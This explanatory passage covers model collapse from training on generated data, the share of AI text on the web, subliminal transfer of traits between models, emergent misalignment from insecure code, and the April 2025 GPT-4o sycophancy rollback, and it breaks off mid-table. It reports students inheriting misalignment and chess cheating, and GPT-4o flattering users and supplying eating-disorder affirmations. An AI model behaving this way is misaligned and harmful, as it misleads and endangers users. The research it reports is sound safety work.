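Errors also arise when the model is too limited to represent the data. For example, if the data form two separate clusters and the model can represent only one, it will put much of its probability in the empty space between them. Even when the model could represent the data, training may not find the best weights. More data does not remove either kind of error.

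### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. Draw $M$ numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Maximum likelihood chooses the Gaussian that makes this sample most probable. Its mean is the sample mean $\bar{x}$, and its variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

This is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

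$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 + M(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages $M\sigma^2$. The last term averages $\sigma^2$, since the mean of $M$ numbers has variance $\sigma^2/M$. That leaves $(M-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, so the fitted variance averages $(1-1/M)\sigma^2$. Drawing the next sample from the fitted Gaussian loses the same fraction again, and after $g$ rounds

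$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^g\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 rounds. Most chains keep less, because a few with a large variance pull up the average. The median is about 13%.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues use that version in their theorem. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance of any single chain still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a rise and a fall of the same percentage leave it smaller. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. Most chains therefore shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant. With 100 samples per round, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original. Each chain's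 mean also drifts, typically by about one original standard deviation over those rounds.

Variance shrinks much more slowly with large samples. With a million numbers per round, 100 rounds reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. In a large body of text, sampling error alone would take a very long time to affect common content. But a fact that appears about three times has a 5% chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the collection is.

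### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was the same size as the original dataset.

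Later models trained without any of the original text lost between 20 and 28 perplexity points. They were still better than the model without fine-tuning, so they had learned part of the task. The decline was minor when every round included a random 10% of the original data. These runs also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

One prompt was about the builders of medieval English church towers. The first model continued it with a flawed but recognisable passage about church architecture. The model nine generations later wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Overall, later models generated more passages that the original model would have given a high probability, but also more strange passages that it would almost never have generated.

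The method of generation probably sped up the loss of variety. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling tokens according to their probabilities. This removes unusual wordings in every round, even if the model is perfect. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

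The mathematical examples assume that each model trains only on the newest model's output. Shumailov and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2025) restates this condition because the original article misprinted it. On the web, however, most old pages stay online when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacing the data in each round with adding new data to all the earlier data.

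Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size for the next round. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every round, and faster at a low temperature. Adding the new stories to the old ones kept the loss level or lowered it. This result held for every model size and temperature they tried. A model that generates molecular structures also stayed roughly stable over eight rounds when the data accumulated, but got worse when new data replaced the old.

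These experiments show how much the results depend on keeping the starting data. They do not measure how well a chain preserves human writing, because the "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Linear regression helps explain the difference. Let $\hat{w}_{n-1}$ be the fitted weights after $n-1$ rounds. The model with these weights labels a new batch of data, with some random noise. A regression on the new batch alone would give $\hat{w}_{n-1}+e_n$, where $e_n$ is the error caused by the noise. If the new batch replaces the old data, these are the next model's weights, and the errors add up from round to round. If the new batch is added to $n-1$ earlier batches of the same size, it makes up $1/n$ of the data and changes the weights by only $e_n/n$.

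Averaging the squared errors gives

$$E_{\text{replace}} = V n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{add}} = V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}V \approx 1.64V$$

where $V$ is the first model's error. With $T$ examples per batch, $d$ uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$.

More data alone would not have the same effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider discarding all earlier data but generating a larger synthetic set each round, so that the model in round $n$ trains on as many examples as it would with accumulation. The error then grows with $\sum 1/i$, without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of $V$.

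| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Add to earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation describes the web better than replacement does, but replacement can still happen when a company fine-tunes a new model on an older one's answers. OpenAI's reuse of model answers, which helped spread the word "goblin" in ChatGPT, combined the two because the company also had other data.

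Accumulating model output can still do harm even when the error is bounded. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the regression model has 100 times as much data as the first model but 63% more error. A developer who collected that much real data would expect the error to fall by about 99%.

### An error floor from a fixed share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, concentrate on this failure to improve. They show that a mix with a small, constant share of synthetic data can leave an error that no amount of additional data in the same proportions will remove. For linear regression with many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

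$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the correct and synthetic answers, excluding random noise. Only the first term shrinks as $n$ grows.

The second term follows from a simple average. If real examples follow the weights $w_1$ and synthetic examples follow $w_2$, a large mixed dataset pulls the fit towards

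$$(1-p)w_1+pw_2 = w_1+p(w_2-w_1)$$

The model's predictions are then wrong by a fraction $p$ of the difference between the two rules, and squaring this gives $p^2c^2$.

A synthetic share of 1% is enough to create an error floor, but the floor can be very low. If $c^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error reaches it at 100 examples per input. The result describes the limit of very large datasets, so a developer could train on a slightly contaminated mix for a long time without noticing a plateau.

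The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The model is a linear regression, or a simplified neural network in which training changes only the last layer.
- The synthetic answers follow a wrong rule, and the size of its error does not shrink as the dataset grows.
- The synthetic share stays constant, and the developer mixes the two kinds of data without removing the worse examples.

Experiments with small networks on images of handwritten digits showed the predicted flattening. The evidence for language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that when a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew. They expect this to lead to a plateau, but they did not train for long enough to show one.

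When they trained GPT-2 models only on synthetic stories, the larger models did better below about 10 billion tokens but worse above 30 billion. A larger model can fit both the original pattern and the generator's mistakes more closely.

In this theory, giving synthetic examples a smaller fixed weight does not remove the floor entirely. The best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, so a developer with enough real data should eventually discard the synthetic data. This conclusion assumes that the synthetic answers are wrong in a consistent direction, so it does not apply directly to rephrased web pages.

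### Do the two results conflict?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so an error curve that levels off at 1.64 times the first model's error does not count as collapse. The same curve counts as strong collapse under the definition used by Dohmatob and colleagues, which is a failure to improve with more data.

The papers also make different assumptions about the generator. The accumulation result assumes that the model has the right form and that random noise is the only source of error, so a larger original dataset reduces the first model's error. In the strong-collapse result, the synthetic data contain an error that remains however large the dataset gets. A chatbot that consistently overuses a phrase is closer to the second case, because collecting more of its answers will not remove the overuse from the data.

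*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a simple statistical model of language and concludes that training on synthetic data alone always causes collapse. When the training data also includes real data, the developer has to limit the amount of synthetic data to keep the trained model close to the original distribution.

Filtering can lower the floor substantially because the floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. If 10% of a collection is synthetic and a filter removes 90% of that text and nothing else, the synthetic share falls to 1.1% and the floor falls by a factor of about 83. But a filter that keeps only fluent and typical examples can make the problem worse, because it removes rare content for the same reason that beam search does.

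### Synthetic data first, real data second

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows that the order of the data can determine whether the error has a floor. The paper studies linear regression trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. The model sees each example once. The error again approaches a floor proportional to $p^2$ when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, but the floor disappears when all the synthetic examples come before the real ones.

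The case of a single input shows why. Suppose the first stage leaves the weight wrong by $\delta$, and each step on real data removes a fraction $a$ of the remaining error on average. After $N$ steps, the expected error from the synthetic stage is $(1-a)^N\delta$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. In a random mix, new synthetic examples keep pushing the weight back towards the wrong value.

The synthetic stage helps if it leaves the model closer to the right answer than its original starting point, after accounting for the uncertainty from training on a limited number of synthetic examples. Li and Zou give an exact condition for this in linear regression, comparing training with and without the synthetic stage on the same real data in the same order. The synthetic stage helps by giving the model a better starting point, but it does not reduce the random error that comes from having few real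 examples.

The table summarises how the treatment of the data changes the result in these regression models.

| Treatment of the data | Synthetic share | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all data in every round | 100% after the first round | Grows without limit |
| Add each round to the earlier data | Rises towards 100% | At most 1.64 times the first model's error |
| Mix real and synthetic data at random, with more of both | Constant | Falls to a floor |
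| Train on synthetic data first and real data second, with more of both | Constant | Falls to zero |

Some developers do nearly the opposite of what the last row suggests. For example, Olmo 3's mid-training mix is largely synthetic. This does not make the mix a mistake, because the synthetic text teaches skills such as mathematics and is not meant to be a random sample of human writing.

### Image generators

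Collapse is easier to see in pictures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small image generators on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces. When each generator's output replaced the earlier data, the faces became less varied until they all looked much the same. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the decline was much slower, but the error still rose. The later generators kept large differences between faces, such as gender, but lost smaller ones, such as glasses and accessories. This result is less reassuring than the one for stories, because particular details can disappear while the average error changes slowly.

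Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, tested replacement with newer model designs. They trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2 models on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained them on an equal number of their own images. Measured using features from an image-recognition network, the generated flowers were eventually as far from the real ones as the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

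The match between the pictures and their labels deteriorated faster than the pictures themselves. After each round, the researchers trained a classifier on the generated flowers and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy fell almost to chance, about 1%, within a few rounds. A picture can still look like a flower when it no longer looks like the species on its label, so someone who only glanced at the images would miss much of the damage.

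Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their experiment supports this only when generated images replace real ones, since no model after the first saw a real photograph. They also examined an existing method that trains on new real images and generated copies of old ones. A simple classifier using the features the method had learned could distinguish the real images from the generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. The generated copies were therefore poor substitutes for the old data, even though the method was designed to use them.

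### Ways to delay collapse

Another approach is to change how the model learns from each token. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* that proposes truncated cross-entropy. This keeps the usual penalty of $-\log p$ but ignores tokens to which the model already gives a high probability $p$:

$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \tau \end{cases}$$

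where $\tau$ is a threshold. Once a token's probability passes the threshold, seeing it again no longer raises that probability, but seeing a different token in its place still lowers it. This counteracts the growing confidence that comes from training on text full of predictable choices. It also means that the model deliberately stops matching the frequencies in its data for the most predictable tokens.

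The study reports that models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The method only delays collapse. It also cannot identify whether a person or a model wrote a token, and human text contains many predictable tokens too, such as the second half of a famous name.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. In the Gaussian example, if one of the 100 numbers in every round is a new draw from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of falling to zero. With ten new draws per round, it settles at about 95%.

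The draws in this example have to be new. If every round reuses the same number, the fitted mean drifts towards it and the variance still goes to zero. One outside document also does much less for a language model than one outside number does for a Gaussian, because the language model has to preserve millions of separate facts rather than just a mean and a variance. A document about jackrabbits, for example, does nothing to keep a fact about church towers in the data.

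### How much of the web is AI-written?

How much this problem affects web-trained models depends partly on how much AI-written text their crawls contain. The best recent measurement comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, taking 10,000 at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and used a program called Open Pangram to estimate how much of the text AI wrote or edited.

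In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did. The second figure is a better guide to what people are publishing now, because the whole crawl includes many old pages.

The second number is also less certain. Pew Research Center explains that only 10–15% of pages in a crawl have a machine-readable date, and that these are not a random selection. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages from the July 2026 crawl, some of them published before ChatGPT. The figure does agree with a study Pew cites, in which Dolezal and colleagues used Internet Archive data and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

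The detector misses some AI-written pages and flags some human-written ones. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and almost all of these were probably false alarms. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the same company's more accurate commercial detector, and the two programs gave the same result for 96% of them. Most pages are human-written, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. The overall trend is therefore much more reliable than the result for any one page.

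The shares also vary by type of site. The table gives the percentage of pages with signs of AI writing, averaged over the six months starting on each date.

| Six months from | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| January 2024 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| January 2025 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The latest .gov figure represents only about five of 669 pages, and this figure and the .edu figure are both close to the detector's false-alarm rate. The growth on commercial sites is far too large for false alarms to explain.

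Typical AI phrasing has also spread. Among dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, "It's not X, it's Y" and similar constructions rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, a 2.7-fold increase. The earlier formula for phrases in a training mix predicts a similar rise, by a factor of $1+0.35\times5.3\approx2.9$, if AI text uses these constructions 6.3 times as often as human text and makes up 35% of pages. The close match is partly luck, since the 6.3 came from particular models and AI text was already online in early 2023. Counting a few famous phrases is a poor way to measure the share of AI-written pages, because the constructions were slightly more common in late 2025 than in early 2026 even though that share kept growing.

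These numbers do not directly measure the risk of collapse. People choose which AI-written pages to publish and often edit them, and the text comes from many models. Developers then filter and reweight the crawl. Their filters may not reduce the AI share, because a classifier that gives clear explanations high scores could rank a fluent AI-written article above a messy human one.

AI text on the current web is mostly added to human text rather than replacing it, so the rapid decline in the replacement experiments is unlikely to describe the next generation of models. More plausibly, models will gradually lose rare content and pick up more habits of machine-written text. The risk is greatest for a developer who updates a model using only recent pages, where the AI share is several times higher than in the whole crawl. Pages collected before November 2022 are almost entirely human-written,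 and Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers who already have such data will have an advantage. But replaying those pages cannot supply human text about later events.

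## Traits passed on through generated data

Generated text can pass a trait from one model to another even when a reader could find no sign of the trait in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a study first posted in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data on another subject. A student model trained on these data picks up the trait.

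### From numbers to owls

In the main experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that gave it a favourite animal or tree. It generated purely numerical data with no reference to the favourite, and the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on this data. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the change.

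The preference also passed through computer code. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which a trait passed through written-out reasoning. In a more worrying version of the experiment, the teacher was misaligned, and its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. Transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

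### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in a few lines. Suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On the inputs used for training, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student takes one small step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. For a squared-error penalty, this step is

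$$\delta = \varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The step leads towards the teacher if its dot product with $\Delta$ is positive, and

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

because a squared length cannot be negative. The inputs can be about anything. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no visible effect on the outputs that the student imitates.

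For example, suppose a model's output is its first weight times $x_1$ plus its second weight times $x_2$, and acquiring a preference for owls raised the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1. On the input $(1, -2)$, the teacher's output is then 0.1 higher than the student's. The student's step is proportional to $(0.1, -0.2)$, so its second weight falls, although the teacher's rose. The dot product of $(0.1, -0.2)$ with the teacher's change is still positive, at $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$. Other inputs correct the second weight, which is one reason a student probably needs many different examples.

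If the student starts from other weights, it has a different matrix $J'$, and the corresponding product is $(J'\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)$, which is no longer a square and can be negative. The student must also copy all the ordinary differences between the two models, which are unrelated to owls.

The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on small networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to imitate the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

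The student's training steps pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers removed this small component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. A small component can therefore have a large effect if it persists through training. Zhang and Chen found that it does not always persist, and that students did worse once the teacher had moved very far from the common starting point.

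### A direction inside the model

The theorem has another gap. A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights at all, so the theorem does not directly explain the main experiment. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran the same prompts with an instruction to love an animal and with a neutral instruction, and took the average difference in activations:

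$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{\text{trait}} - h_{\text{neutral}}\right]$$

Adding such a vector to a model's activations, known as steering, largely reproduces the effect of the instruction. When a student was trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in a direction similar to the vector. In a student trained on neutral numbers, the shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the vector. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

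Adding the steering vector changes what the model says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. The student learns the vector because doing so helps it predict the numbers, and it acquires the animal preference as a result. In another model, the vector for the same animal affects the choice of numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues steered Olmo 3 with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher had written.

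This account fits simple preferences better than skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the best steering vector. The table gives this result and two others.

| Trait | Data for the student | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
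|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter counts | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| French answers to prompts with a female name | 90,000 lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a male name |
| Cheating in a chess game | 100,000 lists of numbers | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The chess result is the closest to something a developer would worry about, and when teachers had no tendency to cheat, their students cheated in at most 7.3% of games. But the conditions favoured transfer. In the last two rows, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text. With text alone, it took 50 times as many lists to pass on the French habit, and its rate never exceeded 17%. In the letter-counting experiment, the researchers trained only each model's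 attention layers, and a more usual set-up gave 44.1%.

Dubiński and colleagues also gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to Nemotron, a model with a different base. Its accuracy went from 9.8% to 9.5%. Direct training on the task raised it to 80.9%, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction made from two small matrices. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was an artifact of LoRA.

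*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all weights trained. With 500,000 different lists, the student with all weights trained also acquired a strong preference. These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average, because Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate where each student showed the trait most.

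Repeating a small dataset passed on less of the preference than adding new examples did. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students still showed less of it than students that had seen 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that memorising lists gets harder as their number grows, while learning the teacher's general bias does not. If that is right, the large datasets used in practice offer little protection against passing on such traits.

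Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when fine-tuning one student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student then named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A test without that prompt would have missed almost all of the change. Direct questions can also miss this kind of change. Some of Feng and colleagues' students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

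### Mixed data and attempted remedies

In a real training mix, the other text should weaken the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) replaced part of a set of 10,000 biased lists with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher, and the student's preference grew with the share of biased lists. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial datasets are larger and more varied, and may contain text that is openly related to the trait. They think this could strengthen transfer but did not test it.

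Some obvious remedies work badly. Feng and colleagues found that a penalty that keeps a student close to its original weights increased transfer, sometimes from almost nothing to a strong preference. They suspect that penalties favour simple changes, and that a preference for cats is a simple change. Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, which holds the student's outputs near their original values early on and then relaxes the constraint. Earlier work had reported success with this method in small language models, but in the digit experiment it reduced accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

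Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is the best-supported precaution, but not a guarantee. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom, and a filtering model that knows the target removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference. The remaining answers can still influence students with other base models. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces in the text that people and language models could often identify. The answers therefore probably carry some ordinary meaning that another model can learn.

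### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Narrow training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly when the cause is visible in the data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and found the same effect with wrong advice in other fields. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists follow-up experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models misaligned.

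When Betley and colleagues added an educational purpose to the requests for insecure code, the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that such models still wrote insecure code at about the usual rate. A plausible explanation is that supplying flawed code suggests bad intentions only when the user doesn't know about the flaw. However, with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models still gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time.

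A programmer can find the flaws in the insecure code examples, and a filter for insecure code would remove them. The synthetic documents about AI that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining can also be identified and filtered, because their message is in the text. The numbers generated by the owl-loving model contain no such visible message. Their effect depends on tiny preferences for some numbers over others, which influence a model with the same base. This is also why wrong advice affects several model families, while the numbers mostly affect one.

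A hurried reviewer can miss even a cause that is visible in the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A reviewer who saw the code without the requests could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

### Scoring data before training

Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic (2025), represent traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, as directions in a model's activations. The calculation resembles Blank and colleagues' formula. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a version in which a model answers questions in different roles, and the researchers average its activations over the tokens of each answer. They then subtract the average for honest roles from the average for deceptive ones to get a direction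 for deception.

To score a dataset, a developer can compare each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y'_i$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt $x_i$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)\right]\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the average activation over the answer. A positive score means that the training answers lie further along the direction than the model's own answers, so training on them should increase the trait. The model's own answers serve as a baseline because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer. For example, any model will probably give a flattering reply to a request for a compliment.

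Related experiments suggest that activations can give a useful but inexact warning. Blank and colleagues steered an untrained model towards each of 16 animals and separately trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that had a preference for that animal. The effects of steering and training had a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen. Steering failed to promote four of the animals, and no student acquired a preference for any of them. Steering promoted the peacock well, but the preference for it passed to a student only after ten rounds of training instead of two. Predicting which preferences can spread, as this experiment did, is easier than finding out whether a given dataset contains one.

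*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers were afterwards. Persona vectors also seem stable enough to prepare in advance. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted from unfinished versions of Olmo 3 still steered the fully post-trained model. But a developer needs a separate vector for each trait, and would have had little reason to make one for a preference for owls.

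### Inspecting the data and recording the generator

Reading synthetic data item by item cannot show that the data are safe, but analysing the whole dataset can reveal patterns that are not visible in single items. Suppose that a teacher model with a bias towards owls starts 11% of its numbers with a 7, and a neutral teacher 10%. A single list of ten numbers gives almost no evidence of which teacher produced it. In 10,000 such lists, the biased teacher would produce about 11,000 numbers starting with a 7 instead of 10,000, a difference of more than ten standard deviations. An auditor with neutral lists for comparison could easily detect this difference, but would still not know that it was related to owls.

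The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for a prompt that accounts for the dataset as a whole. In the mixtures with four animals, it began to identify the right animal at the same share of biased data that began to raise the student's preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest using gradients, the weight changes that the data would cause, because these correlate with the teacher's steering vector. Both methods have so far been tested only on traits much simpler than a tendency to cheat or deceive.

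Developers therefore need to record the base model, any fine-tuning and the full prompt used to generate each part of their synthetic data. The product name is not enough, because two models with different names can share a base, and the teacher's preference in the original experiment came from its system prompt. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which spread partly through reused answers, was visible in the text, but when a trait is hidden, this record may be the only clue to it.

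Models that select or grade data also belong in the record. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a love of owls through pairs of existing answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The method keeps the pairs in which a system prompt about loving owls most increases a model's preference for the better answer. The selecting model does not need to write any text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a judge model's preference can pass to a student through its scores alone. They detected no transfer when the judge had a different base model from the student.

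A record allows a developer to repeat Cloud and colleagues' control, though it does not prove that the data are safe. The developer generates a second dataset with a neutral version of the same model, trains one student on each dataset, and compares the students' behaviour. Both students should have the fine-tuning method, amount of data and system prompt planned for the product, because the same lists of numbers changed one student's favourite animal but barely changed another's.

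## GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025

Developers also train models on people's reactions to the models' answers. ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

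### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

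Some of the answers were silly and others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a dangerous example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

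The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn version was in use for less than a week, so it cannot have caused all the harm they describe over that spring and summer.

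### A second reward signal

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift larger.

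An invented example shows how adding a second reward can change which answer scores higher. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw, and the other praises the plan. Each answer's total reward is its main reward plus a weight $w$ times its rating reward.

| Answer | Main reward | Rating reward | Total, $w=0.4$ | Total, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
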